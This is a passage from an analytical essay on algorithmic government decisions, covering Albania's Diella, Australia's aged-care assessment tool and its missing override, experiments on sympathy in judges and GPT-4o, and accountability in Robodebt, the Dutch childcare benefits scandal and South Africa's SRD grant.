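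Reports differ on who is responsible for Diella. Tirana Times (2025) reported that the president's decree gave Prime Minister Rama direct responsibility for it. A year later, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, an EFE article carried by El País (Uruguay), reported that the government had never designated a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Both may be right, since giving Rama overall responsibility does not establish who answers for a particular tender. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the issue to the Constitutional Court.

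So far, Diella may have made few decisions that anyone could be held accountable for. EFE cites a September 2026 investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished its technical specifications.

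Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that its managers rigged tenders for a criminal group, and the agency's director was placed under house arrest. El País (Uruguay) reports no indication that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing. The investigation still shows a weakness in Rama's argument, because software can be no more independent than the people who control it.

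*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) reported that the government used the avatar in November 2026 to present a new centralised procurement model. Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that he also promised losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand. Such checks would do more for accountability than the ministerial title, provided bidders can also see how the systems arrived at their criteria and prices.

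### Does code make the trade-offs explicit?

Technocrats have a good reply to the charge that algorithm design hides political choices. Caseworkers also trade missed frauds against wrongful investigations, but they never write down the rate. One may investigate three honest people for each fraud she catches, while another investigates thirty, and neither could tell you her ratio. Software needs a threshold, so somebody has to choose a number, and an auditor can work out how many honest people will be investigated for each fraud caught. A legislature that thought ten investigations of honest people too many for one extra fraud caught could order the agency to change the threshold. It could not expect caseworkers to follow such a precise instruction.

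This reply is strongest for thresholds and definitions of fairness, which a few numbers can describe. It is weaker for a target that the designers adopted because the data were available, since they may not have noticed they were making a choice. The numbers can help prevent what Caputo calls values laundering only if people outside the agency see them.

Being explicit can also make a law harder to pass. Legislators who cannot agree on how many wrongful investigations are tolerable may still agree on a law that requires officials to act "reasonably". If software made these decisions, they would have to agree on a number or let a designer choose it. A technocrat may think legislators should have been this honest all along, but the requirement could also leave a divided parliament with no law at all.

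An experiment could show how much an algorithm's design depends on technical expertise. Ten competent teams would each build a fraud system from the same statute and records, without consulting one another. If the systems flagged mostly the same people, the technocrat would have a strong case. If the lists differed, the teams would rebuild their systems using the same target, weights, threshold and definition of fairness. If the lists then became similar, that would show that those choices, more than technical skill, had determined who faced an investigation.

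Agreement among the teams would not be conclusive, because data scientists may share a professional outlook. Researchers could therefore give the same choices to panels of claimants, taxpayers and investigators, and show them the consequences in numbers. If well-informed panels regularly chose differently from the designers, the democrat would be right that the designers had been making political decisions for other people.

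The claim that code brings such decisions into the open is easier to test, because it depends on what agencies do once they have the software. For the claim to hold, they would have to publish their targets and thresholds, name whoever approved them, and let legislators change them. Dutch politicians never debated the automation they paid for, so putting a number in code does not guarantee that anyone outside the agency will discuss it.

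## Whether a just decision needs judgment and compassion for the individual

Legislators could choose every target and threshold in public and still write a rule that fails somebody, because they write it before they know whom it will affect. Humanists want officials who notice such a failure and can act on it, but technocrats expect officials with that power to use it to favor people they like.

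### Equity and favouritism

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. When a law gets a case wrong for this reason, he thought the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. Aristotle called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead strip that builders on Lesbos used to measure irregular stones, which bent to fit the stone.

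Suppose a rule gives more home care to people who have trouble walking. A woman with dementia gets less help under this rule because she walks well, even though being able to walk puts her in danger when she leaves the house at night. An equitable official gives her more help, because the people who wrote the rule would have wanted that. He doesn't have to feel sorry for her, and he may not give extra hours to a charming man who already gets the right amount under the rule.

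In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle advised that good laws should leave as little as possible to judges. Lawmakers think ahead and in general, while judges have a particular person in front of them, and friendship, hatred and self-interest often cloud their view. Technocrats make much the same argument today. They add that once an official has noticed the woman with dementia, the agency can change the rule, which also helps people like her whom a less attentive official visits. On this view, equity matters only in cases too unusual to write a rule for. But changing a rule takes months, and the woman may walk out of the house before then.

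### Ranchordás on forgiving mistakes

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2022) makes a more practical argument in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*. People make mistakes on tax returns and benefit applications, especially when the language is difficult and the deadline short. Officials used to forgive some of these mistakes, but Ranchordás thinks this leniency is disappearing as governments move services online and automate decisions. Old and disabled people lose most because they are more likely to have trouble with these systems and may then fail to claim what they are legally entitled to.

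She defines empathy as the ability to relate to others and to understand a situation from several perspectives, and argues that administrative law should protect it. Before a decision, this means designing forms and websites for people with different abilities, and offering help to those who can't use them. After a decision, it means forgiving honest mistakes in limited circumstances and giving vulnerable people a second chance. One of her models is France, where a 2018 law generally lets people correct a first mistake without penalty if they acted in good faith.

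Ranchordás does not ask for individualised justice or a long list of exceptions, so a technocrat could accept most of her proposal. Software can apply a rule that excuses everyone's first mistake, whether the applicant is polite or rude. Good faith is harder to automate, because somebody has to judge whether a man forgot to list a bank account on his form or left it off deliberately. Her definition of empathy also allows a design team to exercise it on behalf of people the team never meets. That would not satisfy a claimant who wants the person deciding her case to understand it.

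### What Australia's assessment tool measures

The Australian government has removed an official's power to correct a rule in individual cases. Its Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. If necessary, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 established clinical tests, covering areas such as mobility, memory, continence and depression.

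One algorithm then assigns the applicant to one of eight funding levels. These are worth between 10,731 and 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An applicant placed one level too low can lose between $5,300 and $20,000 a year. A second algorithm puts the applicant in a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money.

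The funding algorithm has three layers, as officials explain in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first covers what the person can do for herself. The second covers how well her needs are already met, for example by a husband who helps her dress. The third covers compounding factors, which make her situation more complicated than that of someone with the same abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations, formulas that statisticians fit to data.

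The department collected the original data in 2023, in a three-month trial with 22,002 assessments. Experts estimated from the answers how much support a person would need. The algorithm reproduces these estimates, which may be good, but matching them doesn't show that the funding is enough. Ideally, designers of such a tool would find out what care people with different needs actually receive and whether it keeps them well. Hindustan Times reports no public evidence that anyone did this.

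### How assessors lost the override

Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* describes how, before November 2025, a specialist assessor gathered information and used clinical judgment to approve a home care package. Shortly before the new programme began, the department told assessors that they could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could no longer move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. The department said it would monitor overrides and contact organisations that did not follow the guidance.

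Officials gave two reasons. The Rules set the criteria for each level so precisely that an assessor had no legal power to choose a different level, and a uniform procedure would give similar people similar funding. As under the NDIS law, the state made its judgment once, in advance, for everybody.

The department also expected to be asked how anyone would know that the result was correct, given that "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". In its prepared answer, it cited the 22,000 assessments, the consistency of the results and the clinical judgment that assessors still used when filling in the questionnaire, and promised regular monitoring. Consistency does not show that the results are correct, since software can consistently award too little, as in the home-care example.

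Taylor Fry, the consultants who had checked the trial data, assessed whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would work alongside human decisions. Their remit did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker, and they thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it determined anyone's funding. They also noticed that assessors had rarely used the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial. Critics now say that the tool may underestimate cognitive needs, although the department has since drawn on many more assessments to revise it.

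### A year of complaints

By February 2026 the dispute had reached Parliament, where the independent MP Monique Ryan asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Lynda Henderson, who had helped design the system, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

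Around 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by April. A later count, which Aged Care Guide published while the Ombudsman was still investigating, gave these outcomes:

| Outcome of the review | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. The tool's overall error rate can't be inferred from this figure, because people seldom challenge a result they are happy with. Many errors may also go unchallenged, since a frail person who has just learned that she will get less help than she hoped has 28 days to send a written request, often without knowing how the tool arrived at its result. Reviewers have to apply the same Rules, so some successful reviews may have corrected a wrong answer in the questionnaire rather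 than a wrong formula.

MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, a fast-moving condition, urged the Ombudsman to examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). SocialMag reported that one family told the Ombudsman their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. A person whose condition changes within weeks may need different care by then.

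In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the system, asked the government to allow clinical assessors, by the end of 2026, to override inappropriate results. Her *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that many of the programme's settings in effect ration care, whatever their original purpose. She also pointed out that the Aged Care Act defines high-quality care partly by "kindness, compassion and respect". The Act's statement of rights binds the companies and charities that provide care, but puts no equivalent duty on the government when it sets the rules, including when it decides how many hours of care a person receives.

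### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his findings on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in its fairness and consistency. The department had justified the loss of the override by citing what it called clear legal guidance. Anderson said the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and perhaps still did not, Orange City Life reports.

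Anderson also found that the public could not find out how the answers in the questionnaire produced a result. He said that unless the department became more open, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be true, because specialists with the equations could follow the calculation, but the public did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce the results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment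 algorithm unfair* reports.

This last finding is a problem for both sides, because a formula can't produce a sound result from an unqualified assessor's answers, and an unqualified assessor is also the wrong person to trust to override the formula.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that the officials who approve care could substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation. Anderson also called for a thorough review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, better explanations of how to appeal, and stronger audits.

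Anderson examined the department's claims about testing, but did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but he found that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps explain why officials could point to 22,000 trials even though, as senators had been told at a hearing, nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. His findings justify distrust of how the department built and ran the system, but do not show whether assessors with an override would do better.

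### The government's defence and the Senate's reply

The government has argued that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out fairly. This defence is stronger than critics usually allow, because if assessors had the final say, people with similar needs could again get different results depending on whether their assessor was strict or generous. Critics have produced distressing cases, but they have not shown that the old assessments were more accurate.

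Ministers have nevertheless conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right". From January 2027, they plan to let assessors refer doubtful results to the department in exceptional circumstances. They have also ordered an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

The planned route leaves some room for equity, but only for a few central officials, who can compare cases and record their reasons. This may well make exceptions more consistent, but it will also make them slower. The route is better suited to a tool that rarely fails than to one that regularly underestimates a common condition. Anderson doubted it would be enough.

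In late November a Senate committee agreed with him. Its interim report makes 19 recommendations, including an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators argued that the tools often underestimate people's needs. The committee's Labor members, whose party is in government, reserved their view until the final report, which the committee has postponed to November 2027. The opposition had already introduced a Senate bill that would restore assessors' discretion, require the department to explain how it had used the tool in each case, and let people assessed since November 2025 request reassessment (HelloCare, 2026).

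### How sympathy affects decisions

An override helps only if people are good at recognising which cases need one. Experiments suggest that sympathy is a poor guide. In *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*, C. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) told participants about Sheri, a terminally ill child on a waiting list for a charity's help. Participants could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. About a third of those asked to stay objective did so, compared with about three quarters of those asked to imagine how Sheri felt.

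The priority queue for home care is very similar. When the number of places is fixed, an assessor who moves one woman forward also moves back someone the assessor has not met.

Sympathy for a defendant can sway even trained judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave about thirty American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. They randomly varied whether a precedent, an earlier decision on the same legal question, favoured the defendant and whether the papers made him look sympathetic. His character influenced the judges' decisions even though it had no bearing on the legal question, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges did not mention his character in their written reasons.

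In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent, and its decisions did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

This is good evidence for the technocrat's suspicion, but it has limits. Thirty judges are few, the precedent was weak, and nobody went to prison as a result. Later models may also behave differently. More fundamentally, the case tested favouritism rather than equity, since the defendant's charm was legally irrelevant and ignoring it was right. To test equity, researchers would need to mix cases in which a rule plainly fails someone its drafters would have wanted to help with cases in which the person is merely likeable. A good judge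 would make exceptions only in the first kind of case, so a model that refused every exception would get the second kind right and the first kind wrong.

### Who receives leniency

Research on American courts and welfare offices suggests that some groups get less leniency than others, a systematic difference rather than random noise. In *Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in Sentencing*, David Mustard (2001) examined 77,236 offenders whom federal judges sentenced under guidelines. The guidelines set a range for each case but let judges depart from it in unusual circumstances, much as an official might override a computer. Black offenders received longer sentences than white offenders after Mustard accounted for the offence, criminal history and many other factors. Departures, rather than choices within the range, accounted for about 55% of this difference and about 70% of the difference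 between men and women.

Judges may not be responsible for the whole difference, because court records don't contain everything a judge sees and some departures need a request from the prosecutor. But much of the inequality arose where judgment replaced the rules, as a technocrat would predict.

In an experiment reported in *Deciding to Discipline*, Sanford Schram, Joe Soss and colleagues (2009) gave American welfare case managers descriptions of invented clients who had broken a programme's rules. When the description included a mark against the client, such as an earlier penalty, case managers became more likely to recommend cutting a black client's benefit, but not a white client's. The researchers found a similar pattern for black clients in actual welfare records. Ranchordás wants officials to forgive mistakes, but these officials forgave white clients more readily.

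Taking away the override doesn't necessarily end this inequality. An Australian assessor can't change the funding level, but she still chooses the answers the algorithm uses to calculate it. If she thinks the result will be too low, she can describe an applicant's bad days instead of the average ones, and nobody will record that as an exception. Appeals also favour some people, since a widow whose daughter is a lawyer will find it easier to write to the department within 28 days. An open override with written reasons would at least let an auditor see who receives exceptions.

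### Whether anyone has to feel it

Some compassion can go into rules. According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care, the Australian government has set up an urgent pathway for older people with motor neurone disease. This helps everyone with the diagnosis, including people whose assessors are tired or unfriendly. But it came after patients and a charity had complained for months, and somebody had to be moved by their particular cases before the government wrote the rule. The pathway also does nothing for someone with a disease that progresses as fast but is too rare to have a charity.

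Compassion can therefore help an assessor find things out. An assessor who cares about the woman in front of her may ask why there is a chair against the front door and learn about the walks at night, which the questionnaire may not cover. But she could then write this down, and someone else, or a formula with a suitable field, could be used to determine how much it counts. This is a reason to give assessors time and good training, which the department could do with or without an override.

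An exception clause goes further than a list of diagnoses because it can cover cases its drafters did not imagine. A statute might allow extra funding whenever the standard result would put a person in serious danger. Such a clause makes compassion a legal ground that a claimant can invoke and a court can enforce. Someone must still interpret "serious danger". A language model could attempt this, but the experiment with GPT-4o gives no evidence that one would do it well.

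Budgets probably matter more than either. Head Topics reports that on 30 June 2026, over 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of support, and more than 6,400 had died waiting. An assessor's kindness can't help people if there is no place for them. But money isn't always the constraint. Rebekha Sharkie, an MP, told Parliament that the government had spent $1.4 billion less than planned in the previous financial year. The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers for expanding more slowly than the government expected. The Inspector-General of Aged Care says a place in residential care costs taxpayers around $123,000 a year, against around $30,000 for support at home. A tool that keeps support low may not save money if people who get too little help now enter residential care sooner.

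None of this replaces the mercy that Tasioulas values in a human judge, which has to come from someone who could have refused it. But a person who needs help with showering is entitled to that help and should not have to depend on anyone's mercy. For most care decisions, then, felt compassion is valuable mainly because it helps the state notice what people need. Those who accept the dignity argument will say that compassion also matters in itself when the decision is grave, and measuring outcomes cannot prove them wrong.

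### Comparing overridden and unaltered results

Australia could find out whether assessors' judgment improves on the tool. Assessors can't now change a funding level, but the department could ask them to record what they would have awarded and why. It could also look at assessments from before November 2025, when assessors had more freedom, although these involved earlier versions of the tool.

Checking only the cases that assessors wanted to change would miss the mistakes they overlooked. Suppose they want to raise the level in 100 of 1,000 assessments. Independent clinicians, who do not know which results the assessors disputed, re-examine those 100 people and another 100 chosen at random from the remaining 900. They find that the tool gave too little to 70 of the first group and 20 of the second. The assessors were right in 70% of their proposed overrides, but the random sample implies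 that about 180 of the other 900 people also got too little, so the assessors noticed only 70 of some 250 mistakes. If each override costs $10,000 a year, $300,000 of the total $1 million goes to people whose first result was correct.

The department would then have to check who the 180 were. If assessors noticed the mistake much more often when a relative attended the interview, or when the applicant spoke fluent English, the override would help some people at the expense of others with the same needs.

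Agreement among clinicians shows only that a result looks right to them, so researchers should also track what happens to people. More money may help anyone, whether or not the tool made a mistake. A fair trial would therefore grant a random half of the proposed overrides and spend the same amount on the other half of the trial in some other way, such as a small increase for everyone at that level. If people in the first half had fewer falls and stayed at home longer, judgment would have directed the money better than a rule did.

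The assessors' reasons would matter as much as the totals. If most of the justified overrides involved a few recurring situations, such as dementia in people who walk well, the department should correct the formula, which would also help people whom the assessors missed. But if the justified overrides had little in common, no one could have written a better rule in advance, and the assessors would be exercising equity in Aristotle's sense.

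## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong

The dispute over aged care reached the Ombudsman about five months after assessors lost their override. Other mistakes by automated systems have lasted for years, even after people inside government had documented them. Critics conclude that automation weakens accountability, because everyone involved can say that someone else decided. Technocrats answer that governments mistreated people and hid it long before they had computers, and that software only makes this easier to see. Failures in Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa allow a test of both claims. By Bovens's definition of accountability, the people responsible should have had to give information, defend what they did and face possible consequences.

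### Robodebt and the invented debt

The Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. People on unemployment and student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme's software compared these reports with the yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight.

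Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work to study. For the other 13, she claims a student payment of $400 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. The payment would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $400 a fortnight.

1. Over the year she earned 13 × $2,000 = $26,000.
2. The software divides this by 26 and assumes she earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.
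3. Since $1,000 is $600 over the limit, the software reduces her payment by $300, from $400 to $100.
4. It concludes that the government overpaid her by $300 in each of 13 fortnights, and demands $3,900.

She owes nothing. Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student payment. The policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who analysed payment records for the official inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging could rarely have given the right answer. Only about 5% of people with earnings on unemployment or student benefits had a stable income over the year, and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments did.

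Anyone with a calculator could have found the mistake in Australia's Robodebt scheme, without understanding machine learning. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that the scheme affected about 450,000 people. *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'*, a minister's article from the Department of Social Services, counts 416,000 who received unlawful debts. Some people went without food to pay the debts, and at least two mothers lost sons who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

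### What officials kept from each other

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law, but a separate department ran the scheme. Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on averaging. According to the *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, senior official Mark Withnell told Social Services staff in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Serena Wilson of Social Services left the 2014 advice out of a reply to his office. She also misleadingly claimed that the advice was about a different proposal.

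Meanwhile, tribunals were ruling against averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions and several inquiries by oversight agencies failed to stop the scheme. Each tribunal decision cancelled only one person's debt, so the government could accept the loss and keep using the method on everyone else. It gave up only in November 2019, when Amato's test case in the Federal Court led it to admit the scheme was unlawful.

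The government then wiped $1.76 billion in debts and repaid at least 381,000 people $751 million. In 2021 it also settled a class action, which gave claimants about $112 million in compensation. InDaily's *Judge blasts ‘shameful’ Centrelink robodebt, approves $1.2b settlement* (2021) reports that the judge, Bernard Murphy, was not convinced the government had known the scheme was unlawful and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

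In July 2023 a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). New evidence from the inquiry allowed the claimants to reopen their settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million, more than four times the original compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, an average of $3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose an individual assessment will not start to receive their money until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

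Officials have had much less to fear. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that by June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found seven current and former public servants in breach of their duties. The final count that September was 12. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. Sorensen's *Mistake or misconduct?* recounts that the inspector of the anti-corruption commission then criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest and recommended that someone else reconsider the referrals. On the second attempt, the commission found in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

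Neither of the two will face prosecution. The commission can force witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors can't use those answers against the witnesses in a criminal trial. Without the answers, the commission saw too little evidence to prove an offence. Its power to force answers therefore made prosecution, the most serious consequence, less likely. Taxpayers are paying the compensation.

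### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and can reclaim the money if it later finds that they did not qualify. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, describes how the administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. He calls the scandal a prime example of a statistical model that maximised the recovery of money without safeguards for due process. This overstates the model's role, because three different things went wrong.

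The first was the risk model, which scored applications from 2013. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores without being told why they had scored highly. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found discriminatory. It later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

The law, as the administration and the courts read it, did much more harm. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the bill lost the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays 90% of it, and a mother can prove that she paid only €500 of her €1,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, her recognised costs would be €9,500 and her benefit €8,550, so she would repay €450. Under the strict reading, she had to repay all €9,000, which is 20 times as much. The Council of State, the country's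 highest administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019.

Officials' conduct made matters worse. In 2013 the Dutch press exposed a benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, and members of parliament demanded a crackdown. The next year a fraud team stopped the benefits of parents who used a particular childminding agency in Eindhoven. The team targeted the agency's customers as a group, so it did not need the risk model to select them. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 of these families and called for compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, had made the same points in a memo five months earlier. Her managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

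In the scandal, the model influenced who came under suspicion, while the law and the officials determined the consequences. If the model had been fair but the law still read strictly, the administration would have ruined a different set of families. If the model had been biased but the rule proportionate, the administration would still have investigated too many foreign parents, which is wrong, but an honest mother with a missing receipt might have owed €450.

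In the Netherlands, politicians did face consequences. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, uncovered the facts. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician in Australia, contrasted this with his own country, where no minister had been sacked or demoted over Robodebt. The difference was smaller than it looked, because the Dutch cabinet resigned two months before an election was due and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government. Dutch prosecutors also declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

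### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced a small monthly grant for adults with almost no income, now worth 370 rand, or about 23 US dollars. Regulations introduced in April 2022 required people to apply online. Software checks each applicant against government databases and examines deposits into their bank account. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, points out that the bank check could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money received for somebody else. The income limit is 624 rand a month, so a woman whose sister lends her 700 rand may fail the check even if she has earned nothing.

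The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, of an estimated 18.3 million people in the target group. It has since risen to about nine million. The software did not cause all of the fall, because the government also set a very low income limit, and some earlier recipients may not have qualified.

Applicants refused by the software can appeal, but the appeal repeats the same checks. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, according to the campaigners who took the government to court, the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and 99% of appeals fail. If a third of refusals were wrong, about 333 of every 1,000 refused applicants who appealed should win, but at the claimed failure rate only 10 would. These figures come from one side of the case, but whatever the true error rate is, an appeal that consults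 the same faulty database can't be expected to find the fault.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners and struck down the online-only rule, the bank checks and the database checks. Judge Leonard Twala found that the authorities had used these barriers to stay within budget by "reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people" (Daily Maverick, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*, 2026). Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that sued, told the newspaper that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget without basing it on how many people were in need.

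The government appealed instead of carrying out the ruling. The Treasury says the government cannot afford to comply, while the campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the appeal judges it had never spent the grant's full budget, according to SABC News' *IEJ says SRD grant income assessment is exclusionary* (2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, as Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal* reports, so the court could still overturn Twala's findings.

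Measured against Bovens's three requirements, the cases failed at different points:

| | Information | Debate | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Officials kept the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman | Tribunals rejected averaging one debt at a time, and the government did not have to defend the method in court until 2019 | Refunds, compensation, misconduct findings against 12 people and corruption findings against two, but no prosecutions |
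| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament got the 2017 memo three years late | Members of parliament questioned ministers, but the highest court accepted the strict reading until 2019 | The cabinet resigned and victims got compensation, but prosecutors opened no investigation |
| South African grant | The government published the main rules in its regulations | The High Court examined the whole system, but applicants' own appeals only repeat the checks | A court order, which the government has appealed |

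The South African case counts against the view that transparency is the main remedy. Anyone could read in the regulations that software would check bank accounts, but this did not prevent the harm. Australians and Dutch people, however, might have got justice years earlier if they had seen one or two documents.

### Why responsibility scatters

When a caseworker refuses a claim by hand, she knows the file, applies the law as she understands it and signs the letter. She may be wrong, but the claimant knows whom to ask. Automation divides her work among people who may never meet, and each of them can truthfully say that they did not decide the case. A minister approves a policy and a savings target. Lawyers interpret the statute, designers turn their interpretation into code, other agencies supply the data, and a call-centre worker deals with the claimant.

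When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is responsible for it. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, a phrase Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added that accountability also weakens when people blame the computer, accept bugs as inevitable, and let software companies own their products without being liable for them.

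If the student in the Robodebt example tries to find out who is responsible for her $3,900 debt, the person who answers the phone can see the figure but can't change the method. The managers who run the system can say that the cabinet approved it, and ministers can say that officials assured them it was legal. The officials who know the law work in another department, which has heard that the scheme does not use averaging. The student can't tell which of these people are lying and which have been lied to. In 2026 Jonathan Beach, the judge who approved the new settlement, described officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of what they did.

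In the Netherlands, officials could say that judges had approved the strict reading of the law, and judges could say that parliament had written the law. South Africa's social security agency relies on a budget that the Treasury sets and records that other bodies keep, so a wrongly refused applicant may have to correct a database that the agency doesn't control.

Private companies further complicate accountability because they answer to the agency that pays them, not to the citizen. However, they were not central to these failures. Australia used outside debt collectors, and four employees of the consultancy PwC were among the anti-corruption commission's witnesses, according to Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*. But the scheme was the government's own, so a rule making software vendors liable would have done little for Robodebt's victims.

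The law can name someone responsible in advance, as Australia's disability scheme does by treating a computer's decision as the chief executive's own. A claimant then knows whom to sue, but the chief executive may still not hear about a problem, and Robodebt depended on people not passing on what they knew. Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore aimed several recommendations at the gaps between departments. It proposed that a new policy should reach the cabinet with any legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law, and that heads of departments should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. Both rules would be just as useful for a policy that used no software.

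### The technocrat's reply

A technocrat can point out that it was people who lied and ignored memos in these cases. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the economist Nataliya Ilyushina said that the machine had not failed in Robodebt, but that people had misjudged what it could do. The worst part of the Dutch scandal was a reading of the law that officials and judges could apply without any software.

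Australia's welfare agency also made unlawful calculations before Robodebt. Before December 2020 it used "income apportionment", a practice dating back to 2003, twelve years before Robodebt. This spread pay across two or more benefit fortnights when it was unclear exactly when someone had earned it. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* notes that the agency did this in situations where the law did not permit it. Software may have helped with this earlier work too, so the comparison with Robodebt depends on how much of it staff did by hand.

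One of the stronger arguments for automation is that code leaves a record. The Australian government could find and repay 381,000 people because the software had applied one formula to all of them. If thousands of caseworkers had each made their own mistakes, someone would have had to reopen every file. The Dutch compensation scheme has required similar case-by-case work. Parents have had to apply individually, and staff have spent years working out what officials did to each family.

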